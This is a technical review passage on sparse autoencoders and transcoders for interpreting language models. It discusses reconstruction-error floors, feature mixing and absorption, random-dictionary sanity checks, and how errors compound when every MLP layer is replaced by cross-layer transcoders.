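| Features in the dictionary | Part that shrinks with size | Floor | Total |
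|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 16.8 million | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| 2.1 billion | 0.019 | 0.177 | 0.196 |

The last row has far more features than any SAE they trained. Each row has 128 times as many features as the one above, but the second increase lowers the error by only a third as much as the first. Using more active features lowers the error floor slowly, from 0.199 with 32 active to 0.167 with 256. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

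A fitted floor doesn't prove that the error can never go lower. With enough features, an SAE could act as a lookup table with no error, so the formula must eventually fail. It is also hard to tell a floor from a very slow decline when the data cover only a few orders of magnitude. But the curves do show that making SAEs larger, at any affordable size, would leave a substantial residual. The evidence is strongest for the few layers where researchers have SAEs of many sizes.

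For SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty on feature strengths, some of this floor comes from the penalty itself. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses the ordinary SAE loss, with the sparsity weight written as $2\lambda$, and shows that no additional feature can reduce it once

$$\max_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2 \le \lambda$$

An error of length up to $\lambda$ can remain on every token however large the dictionary is. This can't explain the error floor for GPT-4, because Gao and colleagues used top-k SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty.

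### Rare features, curved sets and dense directions

The most hopeful explanation for what a decomposition leaves out is that it consists of rare features, since a decomposition with enough features and training data could learn them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports some support from artificial data, where SAEs found almost only the most frequent true features.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examine what happens if some features have several dimensions. A network might represent a cyclic quantity as a circle, for example. Four SAE features, pointing both ways along two axes, can reconstruct any point on a circle exactly, but usually two must be active at once. If only one can be active, the SAE has to cover the circle with many directions. Eight evenly spaced directions leave about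 5 percent of the variance unexplained, and 24 leave about 0.6 percent. The SAE could therefore keep reducing its error by adding features to a common circle instead of using them to represent rare concepts.

Whether this is a good use of features depends on two rates. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a multidimensional feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the SAE uses $n$ features to represent it. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features an SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ and just one multidimensional feature, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million.

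A circle causes little trouble because its error falls quickly as latents are added. With one active feature per token, the error from covering a $D$-dimensional curved set with $n$ latents falls roughly as $n^{-2/D}$, so $\beta$ is 2 for a circle but only 0.25 for an eight-dimensional set. In the eight-dimensional case, with $\alpha = 0.5$, a tenfold larger dictionary would discover only about seven times as many features.

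Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this position, because nobody has measured how often a model's true features occur or what shapes they have. They also found that SAEs stopped adding features early when points varied in their distance from the origin as well as in direction. If real activations are like that, multidimensional features may not limit SAEs much.

Later work on real activations suggests that their shape does matter. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate scaling law at each of the 68 layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. They also measured the activations at each layer, including their intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they can vary locally) and their curvature. These measurements predicted how quickly error fell with SAE width at layers left out of the fit,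 but depth alone did not. The team then trained SAEs on 150 artificial sets of points, varying dimension and curvature independently. Dimension determined how quickly error fell with width, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest width.

This is indirect evidence that curved, multidimensional structure is a cause of the residual. At most layers of the two models, the SAEs in common use across the suite come in only two widths, which isn't enough to tell a floor from a slow decline. Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors at only six layers, and these followed the order they had predicted. The relationship between shape and error in real models is also only a correlation.

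Dense structure is another candidate, and in many models one direction dominates. Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. If that direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

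$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

where content FVU measures the error in all the other directions. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across their models, SAEs with 64 active features left 12 to 33 percent of this content unexplained.

The dominant direction hides the residual but causes little of it in most models. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstructions afterwards, the content error fell by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models they tested. Their SAEs were small, with four features per dimension, so some of the remaining error probably came from features that a larger SAE would have learned.

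Handling the linear part separately may help even when it raises the reconstruction error. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a method that subtracts a linearly predictable part of the activation, trains SAEs on the remainder, and later adds the subtracted part back. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78 to 86 percent of the variance, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary SAEs, but they preserved the model's predictions better when several layers were replaced together.

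Dorrell shows that the features an ideal SAE leaves in its residual depend on how they vary with the features it learns. A feature can stay in the residual if it varies widely while each learned feature is off. But if a concept such as "labrador" occurs only when a learned "dog" feature is active, the SAE can lower its loss by mixing some of the "labrador" direction into "dog". The concept is then not properly learned, but it isn't fully in the residual either. The theory covers idealised SAEs, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

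The same work suggests that the residual depends on the text. A GPT-2 small SAE trained on web text broke the theory's conditions when Dorrell ran it on code. In the clearest cases, features for web page formatting responded to blank space in the code, and the residual contained structure that an SAE trained on code could have captured. A researcher using an SAE on text unlike its training data should therefore examine its errors on that text.

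### Better encoders and earlier layers

An SAE might have the right features in its dictionary, but its encoder might activate the wrong ones on a given token. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for a good combination of features for each activation. With the same number of active features, gradient pursuit reduced total FVU by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. So poor encoding explains little of the residual, at least for those dictionaries.

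They had more success predicting the errors at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the earlier components that feed into the residual stream there. Each reconstruction explained 4 to 14 percent of the variance in the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the variance in the total error. This is useful for tracing how one layer affects another, but most of the error is still unexplained.

### What the errors do in one computation

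Average loss doesn't measure what an error contributes to a particular task. One group of researchers examined this in Gemma-2-2B on the task of matching a verb to its subject across a clause. After "The girl that the assistants hate", for example, the model should prefer "goes" to "go". Earlier work had produced a circuit for this task, a graph whose nodes are the SAE features and reconstruction errors that most affect the answer. Several of the most important error nodes are at the last word.

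The group measured performance by $m$, the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. They compared an altered model with the original model $M$, and with a model $\emptyset$ in which every node had its average value:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{altered}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A score of 1 means the altered model does as well as the original. When the original model is unsure of the answer, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score can be extreme, so the group kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. This filtering alone lowered the score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

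They then replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their average values at every layer except the last two, and the score fell to 0.13. Keeping those errors averaged, they restored about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 to their values in the original model, which raised the score to about 0.8. Restoring features at layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect.

The restored values come from a run with the errors intact, so they include whatever the errors contributed. The result shows that most of the errors' effect on the answer passes through a small group of features in the later middle layers, but it doesn't show what the errors contain. No short stretch of early layers was critical, but averaging the errors at layers 11 to 18 together lowered the score to about 0.3.

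The group's preferred explanation is cross-layer superposition, an idea that researchers at Anthropic had proposed. A model may build up a feature over several layers, and an SAE trained on one of those layers might miss the unfinished feature and leave it in the error. If so, the errors at layers 11 to 18 would contain intermediate steps towards the features that appear at layers 18 and 19.

The experiment fits this hypothesis but doesn't test it directly. The group had expected that restoring a single feature for a plural subject would be enough, but it took about 25. The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or older and weaker versions of the same mechanism that the model still uses. To look for features spread across layers, the group trained crosscoders, which are SAEs with one set of features for several layers. Too many of the crosscoders' features never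 activated for the results to be useful.

A reader suggested a less interesting explanation, based on splitting the errors into linear and nonlinear parts. If only the nonlinear part matters, restoring it may just keep the activation within the range that later layers can handle. The group replied that swapping in the errors from a sentence with the other kind of subject also pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors must carry some information about the subject. The reader agreed that this weakened the explanation, though both effects could be present. Restoring the two parts separately would help settle the question, but the group hadn't done this.

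## Low error with the wrong features

A decomposition can have low reconstruction error and still consist of the wrong features. Many researchers have reasonably assumed otherwise, because an SAE that may use only a few features per token should reconstruct badly if those features point in the wrong directions. Testing this requires data whose true features are known, so much of the evidence comes from artificial activations.

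### How a low L0 rewards mixed features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that training itself favours wrong features when L0 is lower than the true number of active features. Their proof uses an SAE with two features, and a numerical version is easy to check by hand.

Suppose activations contain two true features with perpendicular unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with a strength of 1 when active. Only the first is active on 20 percent of tokens, only the second on 20 percent, both on 20 percent, and neither on the remaining 40 percent. The SAE also has two features, but only one can be active per token. Each SAE feature has the same encoder and decoder direction, so the SAE reconstructs the part of the activation that lies along the active feature's direction.

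If the SAE has learned $f_1$ and $f_2$ exactly, it makes no error except when both are active. It then has to drop one, for a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.2. Now tilt the SAE's first feature towards $f_2$ by an angle $\theta$:

$$d_1 = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

On tokens with $f_1$ alone, the squared error rises from 0 to $\sin^2\theta$. On tokens with both, it falls from 1 to $1 - \sin 2\theta$. Tokens with $f_2$ alone still use the SAE's second feature and have no error. The average is therefore

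$$E(\theta) = 0.2\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A small tilt adds error that grows with $\theta^2$ and removes error that grows with $2\theta$, so some tilt always lowers the average error. The best angle is about 32 degrees, where $d_1 \approx 0.85 f_1 + 0.53 f_2$ and the average error is 0.076. Explained variance rises from 58 to 84 percent. On a plot of error against sparsity, the SAE with the true features would look much worse than the one with the mixed feature. But turning up the mixed feature to see what $f_1$ does in the model would also turn up $f_2$.

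If two features may be active at once, the true dictionary has no error, so tilting can't reduce the error. Mixing lowers the error only because of the limit on active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there.

They confirmed this with five perpendicular features, each active on 40 percent of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When the first feature was positively correlated with the other four, the SAE's features for those four each picked up some of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount, and with no correlation they picked up none. Negative mixing is especially worrying for language, where most topics rarely occur together.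 For example, an SAE feature for French poetry could include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature, though the two topics are unrelated.

A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At 18, the SAE learned many correct features and some bad ones, and at 5, every feature it learned was a mixture of true features. The SAE trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction error at that L0 would have rejected the true dictionary.

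Raising L0 late in training doesn't fully correct the wrong features an SAE learned at a low L0. SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong features, while those whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 ended with the right ones.

### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that they could measure without it. If many SAE features contain bits of the same true features, their directions should overlap more. To measure this overlap, they took the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true L0.

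They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 concept-detection tasks, using probes limited to a few SAE features, peaked at about the same L0. Many open SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the range of 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for benchmarking is almost entirely below this peak.

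This is decent evidence that common L0 values are too low, but it doesn't identify a correct one. On Gemma the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend measuring it mainly to rule out bad values. They tested only a few layers and assumed that features are single directions. There may be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some SAE features seemed to fire too often while others fired too rarely. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. An SAE with only 25 features for the 50 true ones gave its least mixed results at an L0 of about 7.6, and those were still mixed.

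### Perfect reconstruction with holes in a feature

Feature absorption can happen with no error at all, whereas a low L0 leaves some. Suppose a model has a "dog" direction, active on 10 percent of tokens, and a "labrador" direction, active on 2 percent and only when "dog" is active too. The natural dictionary has one feature for each, and both are active on labrador tokens. Another dictionary with no error has a "labrador" feature that writes both directions and a "dog" feature that stays off on those tokens.

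Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly, but the first uses an average of 0.12 features per token and the second 0.10, so the sparsity penalty favours the second. Its "dog" feature fires only on examples about dogs, so someone reading those examples would see nothing wrong, but it misses a fifth of the dog tokens. Examining the residual wouldn't reveal this because there is no residual, and splicing wouldn't either because it would leave the model's output unchanged.

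### What an encoder assumes about concepts

Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, but the form of an SAE also limits which concepts can have their own feature. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires when a weighted sum of the activation exceeds a threshold, so it can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates the tokens that have the concept from those that don't. This excludes concepts in the middle of a scale. Suppose a model stores temperature along one direction, with cold at 1, warm at 2 and hot at 3. Any feature that reads this direction and fires on warm also fires on either cold or hot. An SAE could reconstruct the temperature perfectly with one feature and have no feature for "warm".

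Top-k SAEs also assume that every token contains about the same number of concepts. With $k = 32$, a token with 5 concepts may still get 32 active features, and a token with 60 loses at least 28 concepts. BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between tokens, but after training it applies one threshold to all features. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, which may explain why it detected concepts much better than BatchTopK at high L0 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments.

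A more flexible encoder can lower reconstruction error without finding the right features. A matching pursuit SAE picks one feature, subtracts its contribution, and picks the next from what remains. This reconstructs activations better than an ordinary encoder. But in their artificial benchmark SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs got their lower error by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true ones.

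### Recovering known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether SAEs find the right features when L0 is correct and the features are independent. The test used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

In the first version, all the true features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of these features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature. A top-k SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the true features. In the second version, some features were far more common than others, as they seem to be in language models. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43 percent of the features and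 the others only 7 to 9 percent.

The test is hard because random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. With 20 active features, the interference along any other feature's direction is about 0.45, while an active feature typically has a strength of 1. By chance, several dozen inactive features would look as strong as an active one. Still, the top-k SAE's success in the first version shows that the right directions could be found.

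### Dictionaries with random parts

The true features of real activations are unknown, so the same researchers compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that they had partly prevented from learning. One kind kept random decoder directions throughout training. Another kept a random encoder and learned only its thresholds and decoder. In a "soft-frozen" kind, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual scores reflect real features, these SAEs should score badly.

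The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a single-feature probe, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping feature strengths can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as its language.

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Editing |
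|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on an automated test of readability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This seems right for concept detection and readability, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of random features will contain some that match a concept by chance.

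The conclusion is less convincing for reconstruction. Explained variance clearly separates the trained SAE from the fully random ones. The SAE with random decoder directions leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as the trained one. Over three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on concept detection in only 21, and on editing in only 20.

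The soft-frozen SAE comes closer to the trained SAE, with about 45 percent more unexplained variance, but it isn't really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduced explained variance to 0.691 but the editing score only to 0.681, so this objection weakens the doubts about reconstruction more than the doubts about the editing test.

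### A language model with known parts

Real language models, unlike artificial activations, don't come with known features. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer transformer, trained on simple children's stories, whose MLP outputs are made of known vectors. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 strongest are active on each token, so the layer's output is exactly the sum of 8 "value vectors", one for each active neuron. The neurons are also fairly readable, scoring 0.866 on an automated test, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss.

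They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output from the output itself, and the transcoder predicted it from the layer's input. The normalised squared error was 0.01 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE. They matched each true value vector to the most similar learned direction, and the average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. With 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions, the average would be about 0.24.

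So the SAE missed less than 4 percent of the output by squared error, but its features were a poor match for the vectors that produced it. This happened even though the data fit the SAE's assumptions exactly, and the true value vectors were a dictionary it could have learned. The transcoder did better at every sparsity setting, as these averages over three runs show:

| Active features | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
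|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |

Lower error doesn't explain the whole gap. The transcoder with 4 active features and the SAE with 16 have almost the same error, but the transcoder's features are much closer to the true ones.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to what each method has to match. An SAE only has to find a sparse combination that adds up to the output vector, and many dictionaries may offer one. A transcoder also has to determine from the input which features should be active. This helps because, when a gradually changing input crosses the point at which a neuron switches on, the output starts to move along that neuron's value vector. The function from input to output therefore contains information about individual neurons that is lost when their contributions are summed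 into a single output vector.

The researchers overstate their case when they say that a transcoder can't learn convenient but unfaithful features, since a similarity of 0.709 is well below 1 and a transcoder can match a layer's output using a different algorithm. The comparison also favours transcoders, because a wide MLP layer with few active neurons has the same form as a transcoder. The advantage persisted with BatchTopK and Matryoshka transcoders, which choose active features differently from the layer but still closely resemble it. Ordinary MLP layers are narrower and have denser activations, and this model's neurons mostly respond to simple things such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

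### What low error does establish

Low error limits how much a decomposition can have left out. If an SAE explains 98 percent of the variance, it can't have entirely missed any direction with more than 2 percent of the variance, whatever its individual features mean. Low error is therefore enough to support claims about how much of the activation's variation the features capture as a group, although the missing 2 percent may still matter to the model's output. It isn't enough for labelling one feature or changing it to steer the model, which is what most people want SAEs for.

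*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also let the probe use five features instead of one, in case SAE features are meaningful only in small groups. The best partly random SAEs were then only 3 to 8 percent behind the trained ones.

High error doesn't prove that the features are wrong either, since the true dictionary has high error when L0 is too low. Error is most informative when L0 is about right. When the same researchers trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench with 20 active features, the designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by feature recovery, with top-k first and Matryoshka last. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, training on the same benchmark with a somewhat larger dictionary, found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite poor reconstruction. The relationship between error and feature quality evidently depends on the training setup.

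There are also mathematical conditions under which a sparse reconstruction has to be the right one. If the largest overlap between any two directions in a known dictionary is $\mu$, an exact reconstruction that uses $k$ of them is the only one that sparse whenever

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.15$, this guarantees uniqueness for up to 3 active features. Features in SynthSAEBench overlap their nearest neighbours by about 0.15 on average, but an average of 34 are active, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the right features can often be recovered well beyond its limit, but low error alone can't show that they have been.

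It is harder to judge how well the artificial results carry over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because its features are directions that add together, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns from language models, including the mismatch between reconstruction and feature quality. This is a good argument for taking failures seriously, provided that the artificial data isn't harder than real activations in some other way. They estimate that the benchmark's 16,384 features in 768 dimensions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features such a model has.

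Success on artificial data carries over less well. In *Sanity Checks*, the top-k SAE was by far the best at recovering known features, but on Gemma its partly random versions were still competitive with the trained one. The researchers concluded that its advantage came from the simplified setup. Artificial data can also test the measures of feature quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained SAEs with versions that have randomised weights or shuffled decoder directions, and with a perfect "oracle" that has the true directions and strengths. A measure that doesn't rank the oracle first and the randomised versions near the bottom shouldn't be trusted on a real model, where there is no oracle to check it against.

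## Replacing every MLP layer at once

Most of the splice tests so far replaced one activation and used the original model for everything else. A stricter test replaces every MLP layer with a decomposition, producing a global replacement model. Attention weights are still recomputed as usual, but attention and all later features read what the replacement layers have written to the residual stream. The test works on any prompt because it doesn't use error corrections from the original model's run.

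### Why errors compound

Suppose that $h$ is the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$ in the original model, and that the replacement's input differs from it by $\delta_{\ell-1}$. Leaving attention aside, a transcoder $\text{TC}_\ell$ in place of $\text{MLP}_\ell$ changes the error to

$$\delta_\ell = \delta_{\ell-1} + \big[\text{TC}_\ell(h + \delta_{\ell-1}) - \text{TC}_\ell(h)\big] + \big[\text{TC}_\ell(h) - \text{MLP}_\ell(h)\big]$$

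The last bracket is the ordinary reconstruction error, which FVU measures. The old error $\delta_{\ell-1}$ stays in the sum because layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it. The middle bracket is the change in the transcoder's output caused by the error in its input. Attention adds a similar term, which can also include errors from earlier tokens.

If 18 layers each add a new error of length 1, all in perpendicular directions, and pass earlier errors along unchanged, the final error has a length of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$. If each layer also amplifies the error it receives by 10 percent, the final length is about 12. If the errors all point in the same direction, the final length is 18 without amplification and about 46 with it.

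Firing thresholds can make the amplification worse. Suppose a JumpReLU feature fires only when its reading exceeds 2, and its reading in the original model is 1.9. If an input error raises the reading by 0.2, the feature fires at strength 2.1 when it should be off. The original layer's neurons respond continuously, so the same error would have changed the layer's output only a little.

Features in later layers also receive inputs unlike any in their training data. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders only on activations from the original model, but in the replacement model the inputs contain the errors of every earlier layer. A feature may respond badly to such inputs, which moves the next layer's inputs even further from the training data.

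Errors can also build up from one output to the next. Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs in their image generator and produced whole images in four steps, each starting from the result of the last. Errors can build up in the same way when a language model writes a long answer, because each new word depends on the words it has already written.

### The cross-layer transcoder

The simplest replacement model has a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. But language models often strengthen the same information over many layers, so per-layer transcoders need a similar feature in each of those layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

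A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace this chain with features in a single layer, because each feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that the features at layer $\ell$ read and $y^\ell$ is the output of the original MLP, then

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

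Each feature has one encoder direction and a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. All the layers train together on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the length of all of a feature's decoder directions joined end to end, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, making a strong feature stronger costs almost nothing, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than a sum of strengths would be. Including the decoder length does the same job as fixing the decoder columns at unit length in an SAE.

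A CLT should also reduce compounding, because an early feature's contribution to a late layer doesn't have to pass through the encoders in between. But a CLT is much larger. For 17 MLP layers, it needs $17 \times 18 / 2 = 153$ decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders need 17. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours to train on one H100 GPU. They found that CLTs did as well as or better than per-layer transcoders trained with the same amount of compute, depending on the metric.

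### How well the largest CLTs match

These are the largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained, one for a small research model with 18 layers and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
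| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

L0 here counts active features across all layers, so the 18-layer model's CLT uses only about five features per MLP layer on each token, which makes its 11.5 percent error impressive. The error for Haiku is nearly twice as high, even though its dictionary has three times as many features and more of them are active. This fits the earlier finding that larger models need larger dictionaries.

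Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the replacement model predicts text when it runs on its own outputs, which these errors don't measure. They checked how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest 18-layer CLT, the two matched on 50 percent of the test prompts.

They drew the prompts at random from a public text collection and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The confidence limit excludes tokens on which the replacement would easily match the original model, such as the end of a common phrase. The 50 percent agreement is therefore probably lower than it would be on ordinary text.

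If the test keeps only the prompts that the original model predicts correctly, any model that is good at predicting text will agree with the original on some of them, whether or not it works in the same way. The test also can't show whether the replacement makes the same mistakes as the original.

A 50 percent match is still notable, because the replacement has to work through 17 layers of its own errors with about 88 active features per token. But it is much too low for the replacement to stand in for the model. Even a replacement that matched the model on 90 percent of tokens in ordinary text would match it on 20 tokens in a row only about 12 percent of the time, assuming matches are independent across tokens.

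### The layers in the middle

An average error can hide large differences between layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, using 32,768 features per layer and 360 active features per token. When each layer had exactly 10 active features, the FVU was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers, over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 percent in the last layer.

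They then selected the 360 active features on each token from all 36 layers together. The CLT used 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22, and fewer than one on average in the last layer. This change lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points but raised it in the last nine layers, so the average FVU fell only from 27.6 to 27.1 percent. A CLT with the JumpReLU activation that Ameisen and colleagues used did worse, with an FVU of 32.2 percent even with 452 active features, though 41 percent of its features had stopped firing and better tuning might have helped.

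So a better allocation of features helps a little, but the middle layers remain hard. Errors there are particularly bad in a global replacement model, because 17 more layers read the residual stream after layer 19. Average FVU doesn't reflect this because it counts every layer equally.

Reconstruction is sometimes much better in other kinds of models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that CLTs for image classifiers typically explained 89 to 95 percent of the variance, averaged over layers. Explained variance measures the same thing as FVU, so it doesn't show how much the errors compound when the replacement runs alone.

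### Neurons as a baseline

A replacement model made of learned features should at least do better than one made of the model's own neurons. For this baseline, Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a threshold to zero and tried many thresholds. They also marked the threshold at which neurons were about as interpretable as learned features, since strongly active neurons tend to be easier to interpret. CLTs and per-layer transcoders both had a much better trade-off between error and sparsity than the thresholded neurons. CLTs matched the original model's next token more often than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

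Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argue that this baseline was too weak. On Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and at first got the same poor result, with a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. They then trained one linear map to correct the output of the neurons they kept. This brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, although the FVU was still much higher. The same thing happened in other models.

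They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair to transcoders, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence and the usual transcoder loss has no such term. As with end-to-end SAEs, a method trained on the measure used to test it should do well.

The neurons were also worse at detecting a particular two-word phrase. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases and the best neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but harder when weaker activations were included.

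The two approaches also overlap. In 13 open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features whose encoder and decoder both closely matched those of a single neuron. These features accounted for around half of feature activations in late layers. Transcoders may therefore succeed in those layers partly by rediscovering the model's own neurons.

### Transcoders against parameter decomposition

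Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with VPD, their method for splitting a network's weights into simple components. They replaced all four MLP layers of their 67-million-parameter model at once and measured the increase in next-token loss. They tested per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with 8 to 64 active features, trained as usual on reconstruction error. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity.

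Sparsity is hard to compare here because the methods have different kinds of parts. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons, so one active part contains the following:

| Active part | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder feature | 768 + 768 | 1,536 |
| CLT feature that writes to all four layers | 768 + 4 × 768 | 3,840 |
| VPD component in an MLP weight matrix | 768 + 3,072 | 3,840 |

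An MLP layer has two weight matrices, so VPD needs active components in both to compute what a transcoder computes with one set of features. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the methods on three counts: active parts per module, active parts per MLP output (which accounts for the two matrices and for features that write to several layers), and total active parameters. VPD did better on all three.

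These counts leave out the neurons between the two matrices. VPD keeps the original layer's 3,072 neurons and their nonlinearities, which anyone following the computation still has to account for. Each transcoder feature has only one simple nonlinearity. So a VPD component and a transcoder feature with the same number of parameters may not be equally easy to understand.

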